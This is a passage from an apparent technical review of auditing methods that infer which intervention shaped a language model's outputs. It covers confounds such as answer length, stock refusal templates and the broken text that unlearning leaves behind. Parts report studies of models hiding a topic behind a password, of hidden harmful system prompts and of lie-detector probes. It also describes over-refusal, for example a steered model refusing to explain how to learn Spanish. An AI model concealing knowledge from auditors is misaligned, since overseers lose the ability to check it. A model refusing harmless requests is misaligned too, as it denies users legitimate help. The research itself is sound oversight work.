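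Length can also affect the labels. Many studies use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, to decide which answers count as hallucinations. A long answer contains many words that the reference lacks, so it scores low even if it is correct. Janiak and colleagues found that answers over 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold. When they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, adding no information, AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset. An intervention classifier avoids this problem because its labels come from the experimenter's record of which condition produced each answer. The problem returns when an automated judge decides whether an intervention worked, as with the judge that gave higher empathy marks to longer answers.

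Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, report a similar result for models that interpret chest radiographs. They collected 15,408 answers from six models and measured response length in characters. Answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. A statistical model using only length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised this to just 0.858. (Raw length scored 0.782 over all answers. A logistic model with one input normally ranks answers in the same order as the input itself, so the 0.843 may come from a different subset.)

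Much of this success came from the type of question. Requests for a diagnosis produced long answers that nearly always contained an error, while yes-or-no questions produced short answers with far fewer errors. Within each type, the AUROC of length was 0.789 for diagnosis, 0.645 for open description and, slightly worse than guessing, 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. Question type is a confounder in the strict sense because it comes before the answer and affects both length and error. In intervention classification, giving every condition the same prompts removes this problem.

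Some features that seem unrelated to length depend heavily on it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a Qwen model's solutions to mathematics problems. The count predicted whether a solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the researchers removed the part of the count that length could predict. Longer solutions have more room for such words, so an auditor should count them per hundred words. Length did carry some information about correctness, because harder problems called for longer solutions, but it transferred badly to another subject area, where it lost more of its predictive power than any other signal in six of eight models.

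Other classifiers barely use length. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) removed the counts of words and sentences from a classifier of AI-written text, and four of its five most important features stayed the same. Trimming long outputs lowered accuracy only from 91.74% to 91.64%.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) directly tests whether length affects intervention classification. Its method identifies which hidden system prompt produced a set of answers, without using training examples. A base model calculates the probability of each answer after two descriptions of the assistant, such as one that secretly wants to harm the user and one with no special traits. The difference in log probability, summed over 30 answers, separated those two conditions with an AUROC of 0.94. Removing the effect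 of length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01 in nearly every comparison. The exception compared a model told that it loved owls with one given no such prompt, and there the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

Every question asked for two or three sentences, which left little room for length to vary and probably helped rule it out as a confound. Other features of surface style could still be confounds. The owl-loving model used the first person in 56% of its answers, compared with 4% for the model without the prompt.

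### A length explanation that failed

Alam's experiment on attention heads began as an attempt to show that a supposed measure of bias actually measured length. The method examines a model's attention heads while the model answers questions that ask it to choose between social groups. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges. For each head, the method calculates how strongly the head's output points along a reference direction, separately for unfair and fair answers. Heads that score highly only for unfair answers are the supposed bias heads.

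Length was an obvious possible confound because picking a group takes fewer words than declining. In the data used to find the heads, length and the fairness label predicted each other with an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.996. Alam recalculated the head scores by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 across all the heads in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of the ten heads with the highest fairness scores in Qwen were also among the ten most strongly associated with short answers.

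Further checks gave the same result. Shuffling the labels made the head scores unreliable, so the pattern was not noise. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of every answer, which stops long answers from contributing more text, barely changed the correlation. When Alam kept to direct answers and weakened the biased persona in the prompt, the correlation was −0.970. But no reanalysis of the data could separate the two explanations, because it contained hardly any long unfair answers or short fair ones.

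Alam therefore produced the missing combinations by having the model answer the same 60 questions under four prompts. The two original prompts asked for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. A verbose prompt asked for a choice and a detailed explanation, and a terse one asked for a single short sentence. None mentioned fairness or stereotypes. Alam kept the ten heads fixed and predicted in advance that their score would follow length and be almost unrelated to the label.

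Over all four prompts together, the prediction about length seemed correct, with a correlation of −0.758 between the score and response length. Within each prompt, the results were very different:

| Prompt | Correlation of score with "unfair" label | Correlation of score with length | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | +0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |
| Step by step | +0.615 | +0.224 | 40 |
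| Verbose | +0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Terse | +0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |

The score correlated positively with the label under every prompt, but its correlation with length was inconsistent. If the heads tracked length, that correlation should have been strongly negative under every prompt. It was near zero under the terse prompt, where length explained 1% of the variation in the score, and positive under the step-by-step prompt, though the positive figure deserves little weight because the token limit cut off some of those answers. Terse answers averaged only 10 tokens and varied little in length, which would weaken any correlation with length, but the score still varied with the label.

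The overall correlation came mostly from differences between the prompts. The prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in the score, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the label. After adjustment for the other factors, the score was high for terse answers of about 10 tokens and step-by-step answers of about 384, but low for verbose answers of about 165, so it did not consistently rise or fall with length across the prompts.

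Rejecting length as an explanation did not show that the heads measure bias, since they could be responding to the name of a social group. Under the terse prompt, the "unfair" label coincided with the mention of a group in 59 of 60 answers, partly because the labelling program counted an answer as unfair only if it found a group's name. Alam also could not tell which feature of the prompts mattered, because their wording and requested format changed together.

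The auditor's classifier could have the same problem. If the unlearned version nearly always writes longer answers than the refusal-tuned one, the auditor can adjust for length statistically only by guessing how the classifier would treat a short answer from the first or a long answer from the second. The auditor would do better to ask both versions for short and long answers and see whether the predicted condition changes with length. But requesting a length changes the prompt, and in Alam's data the prompt affected the score more than length did.

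## Refusal templates and what remains of them

Many of the short answers that make length informative are refusals, and a model often words its refusals almost identically. This fixed wording, the refusal template, is an even easier clue than length because a plain text search can find it. It is also harder to dismiss as mere style, since some interventions change how a model refuses, and the wording may be part of the effect the auditor wants to detect.

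### Where templates come from

The example refusals used in safety fine-tuning often begin the same way. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, searched 2,163 safety-training responses for stock refusal phrases and found that 1,922 of them (89%) opened with a statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave an explanation. The explanation depends on what the user asked, but the opening would fit almost any request.

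To find out what the opening statement does, Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models, which had no earlier training as assistants, on several versions of the same data that differed only in the opening, with the same requests and explanations. They then tested each model on harmful requests and on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the share of harmless questions that Llama 3.1 answered in two test sets, XSTest-Safe and OKTest.

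| Opening of the training refusals | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| None (explanation only) | 71% | 60% |
| A standard refusal statement | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusal statements | 55% | 55% |

All four versions complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one test set and between 2% and 6% in another. The third row is surprising because "Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal, yet it reduced the number of answers nearly as much as the refusal statement did. Repetition alone seems to cause much of this reduction, probably because the model learns to link the familiar opening with alarming words in the request. Varying the wording helped, but not as much as leaving the statement out.

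Kim and Kim also added the refusal statement only to the 51 or so training examples whose request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for a model trained on explanations alone. Its answers to questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. (Questions about money were an exception, and became less likely to get an answer whichever word Kim and Kim chose.)

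The auditor's refusal-tuned version and another refusal-tuned model could therefore decline different questions, as well as phrase their refusals differently, just because their training examples used different first sentences.

### How uniform refusals are

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and coded the refusals by wording and by the reason given. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 mostly refused without giving a reason. Of GPT-4o's 144 refusals of this kind, 72% read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," and many of the others differed only by an added "but". The smaller Llama usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request." Searching for "assist" and "fulfill" would probably tell most of these refusals apart.

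Those three models are the oldest of the 16. The newer ones usually give a reason, most often an ethical one, and their wording varies more. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older survey of nine models, also found a strong tendency to reuse particular opening phrases. Three openings accounted for 93% of the refusals from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, most often "I apologize". OpenAI's GPT models tended to start with "I'm sorry, but", and Llama 3 with "I cannot".

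Refusal habits such as apologising can disappear within two years. Li, Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 did so in 0–4%. But the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 still apologised in 61% of its refusals, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so in 14%.

A model's refusals are very consistent, though, as long as the model stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 13 of the models and a partly different set of prompts, and the frequencies of apologies, offers of help and other features changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

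The topic of the request also affects the wording. Models expressed sympathy or concern in 23% of their refusals about sexual crimes, compared with 8% for hate speech. This is another reason to give every condition the same prompts.

Boilerplate can be recognised from the probabilities a model gives to the possible first tokens of its response. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) collected about 3,000 chats that should lead to a refusal, a reply to thanks, a greeting or an ordinary answer. They recorded these probabilities for each chat and labelled it using the three other chats with the most similar probabilities. The labels were correct between 97.4% and 99.8% of the time across seven models, even though only the top 20 tokens' probabilities were available for two of them.

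Kainan and Zychlinski had an easier task than an auditor does. They classified types of response, not interventions, and the chats that led to refusals differed greatly in topic from the ordinary ones. An auditor with only the text also can't see the probabilities. Still, their result is a reason to be wary of controlling for length by cutting every answer to its first dozen tokens, because that would keep the template and remove much of everything else.

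Kainan and Zychlinski also asked several small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade giving it. With the prohibition, the first-token probabilities moved towards those of refusals from safety training. The recipe is one example, though they report similar results from other requests. The shift suggests that an instruction to decline can trigger a refusal template already in the model's weights. The auditor's prompted and refusal-tuned versions might then open with the same apology, and a classifier would need some other clue to tell them apart.

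### Residue in answers that are not refusals

Refusal-template residue is any whole or partial refusal template left in a condition's outputs, including outputs that are not refusals. The auditor's three versions all started from one model, so they may share any templates it had already learned. Residue helps a classifier only if an intervention adds a template, removes one, or makes one appear in new places.

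An apology can come before a full answer. When someone asked one of Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models how to shoot a goal in football, it apologised, said that as an AI language model it had no physical abilities, and then gave tips on shooting. Among responses to toxic prompts, Li, Liu and colleagues separately count those that start by refusing and then comply. These made up 52 of 510 responses from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, but only eight from Claude 3 Opus. Fine-tuning on examples that all open with an apology could easily make the refusal-tuned version apologise before answering. The prompted version's answers about football would probably not change, because its instruction is about one private individual.

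The phrase "As an AI" can indicate different conditions in different experiments. In the earlier experiment with paranoid models, the instructed model kept its AI disclaimers and the fine-tuned one dropped them. Steering can add such phrases. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used a tool that splits Gemma 2's activations into thousands of features. While the model answered 50 ordinary questions, they raised 250 features to the level usual for questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. Seven of the answers became refusals or evasions, typically on the grounds that a language model can't personally learn or experience things.

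Raising the features typical of harmful requests led to eight refusals, which contained safety warnings about harmless subjects. In one, Gemma declined to explain how to learn Spanish because learning a language is "potentially dangerous". Random features caused no refusals in 150 answers. Most of the steered answers contained no such language, but even a rare phrase can be a strong clue, like Du and colleagues' quotation mark.

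Refusal templates can also end with an offer of other help. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 55% of refusals offered help with something else. If a token limit cut short more of the unlearned version's answers, it would also remove more of its closing offers. The missing offers would then be an artifact of the pipeline, even though the model wrote the ones that remain.

### Different wording at the same refusal rate

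Steering can change the wording of refusals while leaving their frequency almost the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) built 11 steering directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline or not simply carry out. The requests included asking for help with crimes, questions that treat the model as a person, and requests too incomplete to answer.

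Strong steering made Gemma 2 refuse nearly everything. Depending on the steering direction, it refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The reasons it gave varied much more. A language model judge classified the responses to 25 harmful prompts for each direction. When the direction was built from questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's own limitations. When it was built from incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the request as unclear. When it was built from a general collection of harmful requests, every refusal cited safety or ethics.

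Steering along different directions produced different answers to a question about how to steal money from an old lady. The model said in one answer that it was an AI and couldn't steal, in another that it couldn't understand the question, and in another that stealing is illegal and immoral.

The wording narrows down the direction without identifying it. Safety was the most common reason for seven of the 11 directions on Gemma, nine on Llama 3 and eight on Qwen. Suppose a classifier knew only whether a Gemma refusal cited the model's limitations, safety or an unclear request. Its best strategy would be to name one direction for each reason, which gives an accuracy of roughly

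$$\frac{1.00 + 1.00 + 0.76}{11} \approx 0.25.$$

Chance is 9%, so deleting the reason from the text would remove information about which vector the experimenter added.

Khindkar and Povarova provide a more controlled test, because they changed the wording of answers that were already refusals or evasions. They steered Gemma with a direction for harmful content while it answered ten questions about its own instructions. Terms typical of safety refusals, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens as the steering became stronger. Random directions of the same size left the rate between 1.13 and 2.16. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, and its text stayed coherent.

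The experiment is small, and the word list included general phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase is a shift towards more formulaic refusals. The effect was also lopsided, since on harmful requests, adding the direction for questions about the model raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" only from 0.21 to 2.75. But the increase grew steadily with steering strength, and random directions gave flat results, which is good evidence that the direction itself changed the vocabulary. Whether the vocabulary is evidence of steering depends on which other interventions could have produced it. A system prompt that told Gemma to mention harm in every refusal might produce the same words.

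A training goal can also change the form of refusals directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two OpenAI models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One, CE-Refusal, learned either to comply fully or to refuse. The other, CE-SafeComplete, learned to help as much as the safety policy allows. In the reinforcement learning stage, its reward for a response was

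$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ is a safety score and $h$ a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives and explaining a refusal well.

Some invented scores show why this discourages bare refusals. A one-line refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that includes a reason and a safe alternative might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.7$, for a reward of 0.7. A full answer to a dangerous request has $s = 0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

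The trained models differed accordingly. On malicious requests, CE-SafeComplete's safe answers scored more than one point higher on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4. A hard refusal scores 1 on that scale, general safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives that serve the user's goal score 3.

Nobody trained a classifier on this pair of models, but one could probably do well by looking for explanations, lists of alternatives and offers of further help. Those features are post-treatment variables, and they are close to what the training was meant to produce. Rewriting every refusal into one fixed template, a control discussed later, would therefore erase much of the difference between the two models. The features would still be weak evidence of how either model decides what is safe, since someone could also use a system prompt to request an alternative with every refusal.

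### Scorers that search for phrases

Researchers often count refusals with a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, compared their program with an independent judge on 160 outputs, half of them refusals. The program labelled 47 outputs as refusals, 46 of them correctly (97.9% precision), but missed 34 of the 80 refusals (57.5% recall). It tended to miss soft refusals, in which the model declines without a stock phrase, for instance by saying that the request perpetuates a harmful stereotype.

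The program and the judge agreed on 78.1% of all outputs. Agreement fell to 60% at the second-highest steering strength and 50% at the highest, where many outputs had broken down into repetition. Half the outputs at each strength were refusals, so a program that never labeled an output a refusal would also have reached 50%.

These errors do not affect an intervention classifier's labels, but they matter when the experimenter uses a phrase search to choose a steering strength, match conditions for refusal rate, or decide which outputs to keep. Khan and colleagues, for instance, looked for the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They expect the missed refusals made their estimates of this strength too high.

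Missed refusals do the most harm when one condition has more of them. Suppose the auditor's refusal-tuned and unlearned versions both decline 80% of questions about the private individual, but the program catches 95% of the refusal-tuned version's formulaic refusals and only 40% of the unlearned version's softer ones. It will report refusal rates of 76% and 32%, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the unlearned version answers most of the questions. If the auditor then keeps only the detected refusals, to compare only refusals, the unlearned version's sample will consist of the answers that most resemble the other version's. A classifier trained on these refusals may find little difference between the two versions, although their full outputs differ a great deal.

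Khindkar and Povarova's results show that a phrase search can exaggerate the effect of an edit. They removed 250 features associated with questions about the model itself, then put 20 such questions to Gemma. According to their phrase-based classifier, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 35%. A language model judge labelled 65% of the original answers as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without openly refusing. After the edit, it labelled 40% as formal refusals, 50% as deflections and 10% as neither. Gemma was still refusing or deflecting 90% of the questions, mostly in different words.

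Language models judge refusals better than phrase lists do, but they too can misclassify responses that contain remnants of a refusal. Kim and Kim had people and two automated judges rate one fine-tuned model's responses to harmless questions. On XSTest-Safe, people counted 74% of the responses as real answers, compared with 81% for a judge with lenient criteria and 71% for one with strict criteria. The lenient judge accepted responses that refused at first and then offered only general suggestions. Across XSTest-Safe and a second set of questions, its agreement with people was 0.48 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for the strict judge.

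### One phrase and 85% accuracy

Suppose that a stock apology appears in 90% of the refusal-tuned version's outputs and 20% of the unlearned version's, and that the auditor has equally many outputs from each. One rule is enough to sort them quite well: label an output "refusal-tuned" if it contains the apology and "unlearned" if it doesn't. The accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 (0.90) + \tfrac12 (1 - 0.20) = 0.85.$$

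The AUROC is also 0.85. When one output is drawn from each version, the apology appears only in the refusal-tuned one with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The two outputs tie with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$, and ties count half, adding 0.13. If the auditor collects three independent answers from a version and goes with the majority, accuracy rises to about 93%. Most of the success of a classifier with 95% accuracy on these two versions could therefore come from a single phrase.

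In this example, a missing apology is stronger evidence than an apology, because a missing apology is eight times as probable under the unlearned version, while an apology is only 4.5 times as probable under the refusal-tuned version. The classifier could therefore seem to be detecting something distinctive in the unlearned version's answers when it is only detecting that they don't apologise. A tool that highlights the most influential words in an answer would not reveal this, because there would be no apology to highlight.

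The rule also fails when the template changes. If the next refusal-tuned version apologises in only 4% of its outputs, like some of the models from early 2026, the rule will be right $\tfrac12(0.04) + \tfrac12(0.80) = 42\%$ of the time, which is worse than guessing. This would happen even if the developer changed only the wording of the training refusals.

An obvious check is to mask the apology by deleting it or replacing it with something neutral. The one-phrase rule's accuracy would then drop to 50%. With a more complex classifier, masking only the test outputs shows whether it relies on the phrase, although accuracy may also fall because the edited text differs from the training data. Training a new classifier on masked outputs shows how much it can learn from the rest of the text.

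If the new classifier still reaches 93%, the apology was unnecessary, but the classifier may have switched to closing offers, answer length or the reason given for declining. Masking can also leave evidence of the apology. A visible placeholder marks where it was, and plain deletion may leave answers that start with "but I can't".

If accuracy falls to 60% instead, the phrase contained most of the information the classifier could use. This does not prove that the phrase was an artifact, because an intervention can change refusal wording as part of its intended effect, as safe-completion training does. It also does not prove that the two versions decline for the same internal reason. Masking a bare refusal leaves almost no text, so the classifier may fail for lack of input.

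The auditor can learn more by varying the phrase and the intervention separately. One way is to swap the templates between the two versions' outputs, which a later section describes. Another is to copy Kim and Kim's design and fine-tune a second refusal-tuned version on the same requests and explanations, without the opening apology. If the classifier labels this version's answers "unlearned", it has been detecting the apology. If it still labels them "refusal-tuned", it must be using something else the two refusal-tuned versions share, which could be their explanations or just their length.

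## Degraded text and the detection of unlearning

Some unlearning methods leave the model writing broken text, such as one word repeated over and over, stray punctuation, or incomplete sentences, instead of answering or refusing a question. Broken text would immediately identify the auditor's unlearned version, but it would not show whether the person's data were gone. It also explains much of the success of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained to tell unlearned models from their originals, which is the closest existing case of intervention classification.

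### Two ways to unlearn

Chen and colleagues tried to remove knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. Their forget set was 3,668 multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which experts wrote as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They applied two methods to every model.

The first, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles activations. For a text $x$ on the unwanted topic, training minimises

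$$\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2,$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activation at a middle layer, $v$ is a random vector that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ sets its size. Whatever the hazardous question, this layer then passes on much the same noise, and the later layers have little to work with. A second term, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also describes, keeps the activations for ordinary text close to those of the original model. RMU changes the weights of only about three layers.

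The second method, NPO (negative preference optimisation), works on the probabilities of answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it to repair gradient ascent, an older method that makes the unwanted answers less and less probable with no stopping point. Gradient ascent soon has the model writing gibberish on every subject. NPO is direct preference optimisation with rejected answers only. Its loss for an unwanted answer is

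$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the answer's present probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting. Each training step points the same way as in gradient ascent, but with a weight of $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start, when $\rho = 1$, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less probable than before. For a fifty-token answer, that means each token has become about 1.6 times less probable. NPO therefore slows the collapse without ruling it out.

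### What the classifiers had to do

The models were Zephyr-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi-34B, which range from about 7 to 34 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and unlearning method, using answers to 2,900 of the hazardous questions and 2,900 questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. They tested each classifier on answers to 355 new questions from each source and to 355 everyday requests from UltraChat, which was not used in training. Each classifier chose only between the original model and one unlearned version, so none had to distinguish RMU from NPO.

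One kind of classifier read the text. After NPO, it was right between 98.9% and 100% of the time on every model and every set of prompts. After RMU, its accuracy varied widely:

| Model after RMU | Hazardous questions | Exam questions | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

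The other kind used the activations of the model's final layer for each token of the answer. It scored at least 98% in all these cases.

### Why NPO is so easy to detect

The NPO models wrote broken text even when the question was unrelated to weapons. Yi answered an exam question about public health with a string of reserved tokens, which are meant for technical uses and never belong in an answer. Zephyr answered a question about economic growth with the word "Solution", a few function words and some commas. Across 3,000 exam questions, the word overlap between Yi's answers before and after NPO was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.249 for RMU. A program looking for reserved tokens and runs of punctuation would probably have classified many of these answers correctly.

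The classifier could detect unlearning even when the model lost little of its ability. NPO lowered Yi's exam score from 72% to 42% and Qwen's only from 78% to 72%, but unlearning was just as easy to detect in Qwen.

The broken text also did not correspond to one change in how the models behaved. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. On exam questions, NPO cut Zephyr's entropy from 3.37 to 0.46, so that Zephyr nearly always had one favoured token. The same training objective raised Yi's entropy from 1.89 to 5.97, yet a classifier could recognise both models' text almost every time.

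NPO does not have to degrade text this much. Zhang and colleagues proposed it partly because it produced more sensible answers than gradient ascent. They tested it on a different task, unlearning the biographies of invented authors, while Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps at learning rates that differed tenfold between models. The near-perfect accuracy may therefore be due as much to these training runs as to NPO.

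Tiwary and colleagues tested more directly how well degraded text works as a clue, though on a different classification task. They asked whether an attacker could use an unlearned model's answers to distinguish questions about deleted authors from similar questions about authors who had never been in the data. One of their scores measures only repetition, as the share of two-, three- or four-token sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones. After a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the data to be kept, this score alone had an AUROC above 0.97. After another version, which gives less weight to tokens that are already improbable, its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on model size.

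They also tested a combined score for repetition and refusal cues on a model retrained from scratch without the deleted authors, and the AUROC was about 0.5. This result is useful to an auditor because the retrained model is the one that meets the strict definition of unlearning, and its answers about the deleted authors look no odder than its answers about strangers. The degraded text results from the shortcut that practical unlearning methods take, not from the absence of the knowledge.

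An unlearning method can also go undetected by this test if it degrades all of the model's answers. After NPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, questions about deleted authors got no higher abnormality scores than other questions. But that model also reproduced only 22% of the details it was supposed to keep, so its answers on other subjects had probably suffered too. The breadth of the trace seems to depend on the unlearning objective. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that NPO exposes a broad set of forgotten prompts, while the LUNAR method leaves a narrower signal, consisting of refusals.

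### Two different clues after RMU

RMU also degrades the text a model writes in response to hazardous questions. When asked why certain viruses keep circulating, the unlearned Yi kept repeating "and" and "around". Chen and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, or how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, and found that it shifted clearly on hazardous questions. This degradation is enough to explain the 91% to 95% accuracy in detecting unlearning on those questions.

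In this case, though, the pattern of degraded text is evidence of the method used. RMU is meant to scramble activations for one topic and leave the rest alone, so a model that writes gibberish about viruses but good prose about economics fits what we would expect from RMU. An auditor could detect this contrast by comparing fluency across topics, but a classifier that judges one answer at a time cannot.

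General questions are harder, and for Zephyr the text classifier's 54% accuracy on exam questions is barely distinguishable from guessing. With two answers to each of 355 questions, a classifier that guessed would usually score within four percentage points of 50%.

Changing the training data shows that the classifier had been using at least two clues. When Chen and colleagues trained it on hazardous questions only, it was right 92% to 97% of the time on new hazardous questions, but only 52% to 61% on exam questions and 52% to 59% on everyday requests. It had presumably learned to recognise gibberish, and there was none to recognise. The reverse also held. Trained on exam questions only, the classifier for Yi reached 99% on exam questions and 69% on hazardous ones. If a single trace of unlearning ran through all of Yi's answers and the classifier had found it, its accuracy should have carried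 over in both directions. (After NPO, training on hazardous questions alone was enough for at least 97% everywhere, since the text was broken everywhere.)

Loss of fluency does not seem to explain Yi's 96% on exam questions, because the original's answers and the unlearned version's had indistinguishable perplexity. But perplexity measured with GPT-2 does not necessarily reflect a change in length or layout. In one published pair of answers, the original goes through the options one by one and ends with a line headed "Final Answer", while the unlearned version writes continuous prose. In another pair, both answers follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues report no control for length or fluency and no classifier restricted to surface features, so it is unknown how much of the 96% could come from such differences.

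In further tests with GPT-2 as the classifier's encoder, accuracy on Yi's exam answers was still 96%, but on everyday requests it fell from 87% to 62%. The exam prompts asked for an analysis followed by a final answer, and the other prompts did not. The clue this classifier relied on largely disappears without that format, so it may well be part of the format.

They also had another model paraphrase Llama's answers without changing the meaning. The classifier's accuracy after RMU fell from 78.9% to 78.1% on exam questions and hardly changed elsewhere, so it probably did not rely on exact wording. It could still have used the order of points, the amount of detail or the approximate length, since a faithful paraphrase preserves all three. It is also unclear whether the responses or the queries were paraphrased, because two descriptions of the test disagree. If it was the queries, the test does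 not control for style.

A third check adds less than it seems to, because it counts a success if the classifier correctly labels any of several answers sampled for the same question. With three answers, guessing at random between two labels would succeed 87.5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. But their four models come from four different families, and detection was slightly harder for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The constant $c$ also ranged from 6.5 for Zephyr to 460 for Qwen. Size, family and the intervention's settings all varied together, so Yi's result could come from any of them.

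### What the activations add

The activation classifier recognised RMU in Zephyr's exam answers 98.6% of the time, compared with 54% for the text classifier. Surface style can hardly explain this difference. Zephyr's activations evidently contain a sign of the intervention that is missing from the text, or at least not there in a form the text classifier could use.

But a classifier can detect the intervention without detecting forgetting. RMU alters the weights of a few layers, which slightly shifts every later activation. Fine-tuning those layers on recipes would shift the activations too. Chen and colleagues did not include a harmlessly fine-tuned model, so their classifier may have detected only that the weights had changed.

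To locate the change, they projected each layer's activations from 3,000 exam answers onto the direction in which those activations varied most. After NPO, the two models separated clearly in the final layer. After RMU, the models overlapped there, but shifts appeared in layers that RMU had edited or used as its target, such as layer 7 in Zephyr and layers 13 to 15 in Yi. This is closer to evidence about mechanism than any accuracy figure, because the shifts appear where the method acts. However, they were measured on exam questions, about which the model was not supposed to forget anything.

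Chen and colleagues' activation classifiers worked unevenly on models they were not trained on, a more general test that a later section discusses. Those trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi were 94% to 99% accurate on one another's models and 75% to 82% accurate on Llama. The one trained on Llama was 58%, 49% and 52% accurate on the other three. The way the activations were processed may explain part of this difference. Each record had 409,600 numbers for Zephyr and 512,000 for Llama, and Chen and colleagues compressed longer records or padded shorter ones with zeros to make them fit.

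The successful transfers are harder to explain than the failures. Different developers trained Zephyr and Qwen separately, so there is no reason for the thousandth number in Zephyr's activations to mean the same thing as the thousandth in Qwen's. A classifier trained on one model that still reaches 99% accuracy on the other is probably using something coarse, such as the overall size of the activations. It could even be using response length, if answers that end early leave part of the fixed-size record blank.

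*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes an activation probe that appeared to detect a model's knowledge but did not. The probe scored 0.985 on two-option questions when the model was lying, but it only had to read the model's answer and reverse it. When Dingeto fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on lies, its score fell to chance.

A second probe passed that test. It identifies which of several options a model's activations represent as correct, regardless of the answer the model outputs. In models that still contained the right answer but did not output it, the probe usually found it. After RMU, its accuracy on one model fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. This probe tests for the knowledge itself, whereas a classifier trained on the labels "original" and "unlearned" can succeed by using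 any difference between the two models.

### Hiding knowledge in fluent text

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) object in *Seamless Deception* that detectors of unlearning may succeed mainly because unlearning degrades the model's prose. To test whether a model can be detected when its prose is intact, they built models that conceal a topic (athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy) unless the user supplies a password. They fine-tuned some of the models to do this, using gradient ascent, training on refusals or direct preference optimisation. They gave the others only a system prompt with instructions to refuse or change the subject.

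Ashok and colleagues then asked these models and their unaltered originals for short stories unrelated to the hidden topic, and trained a small language model to tell the two sets apart. The easier test used a classifier trained on stories from the same model, and the harder test used one trained on the other models and the other four topics.

Fine-tuned concealment was easy to detect even in the harder arrangement, with accuracy averaging about 98% and always above 95%. Accuracy for prompted concealment averaged only 63% and never exceeded 73%, and in the harder arrangement the classifier failed in most cases. Ashok and colleagues write in their abstract that the classifiers do not reliably generalise to new models and topics, which fits the results for prompted models. Later in the paper they write that the classifiers do reliably generalise, which fits only the results for fine-tuned models.

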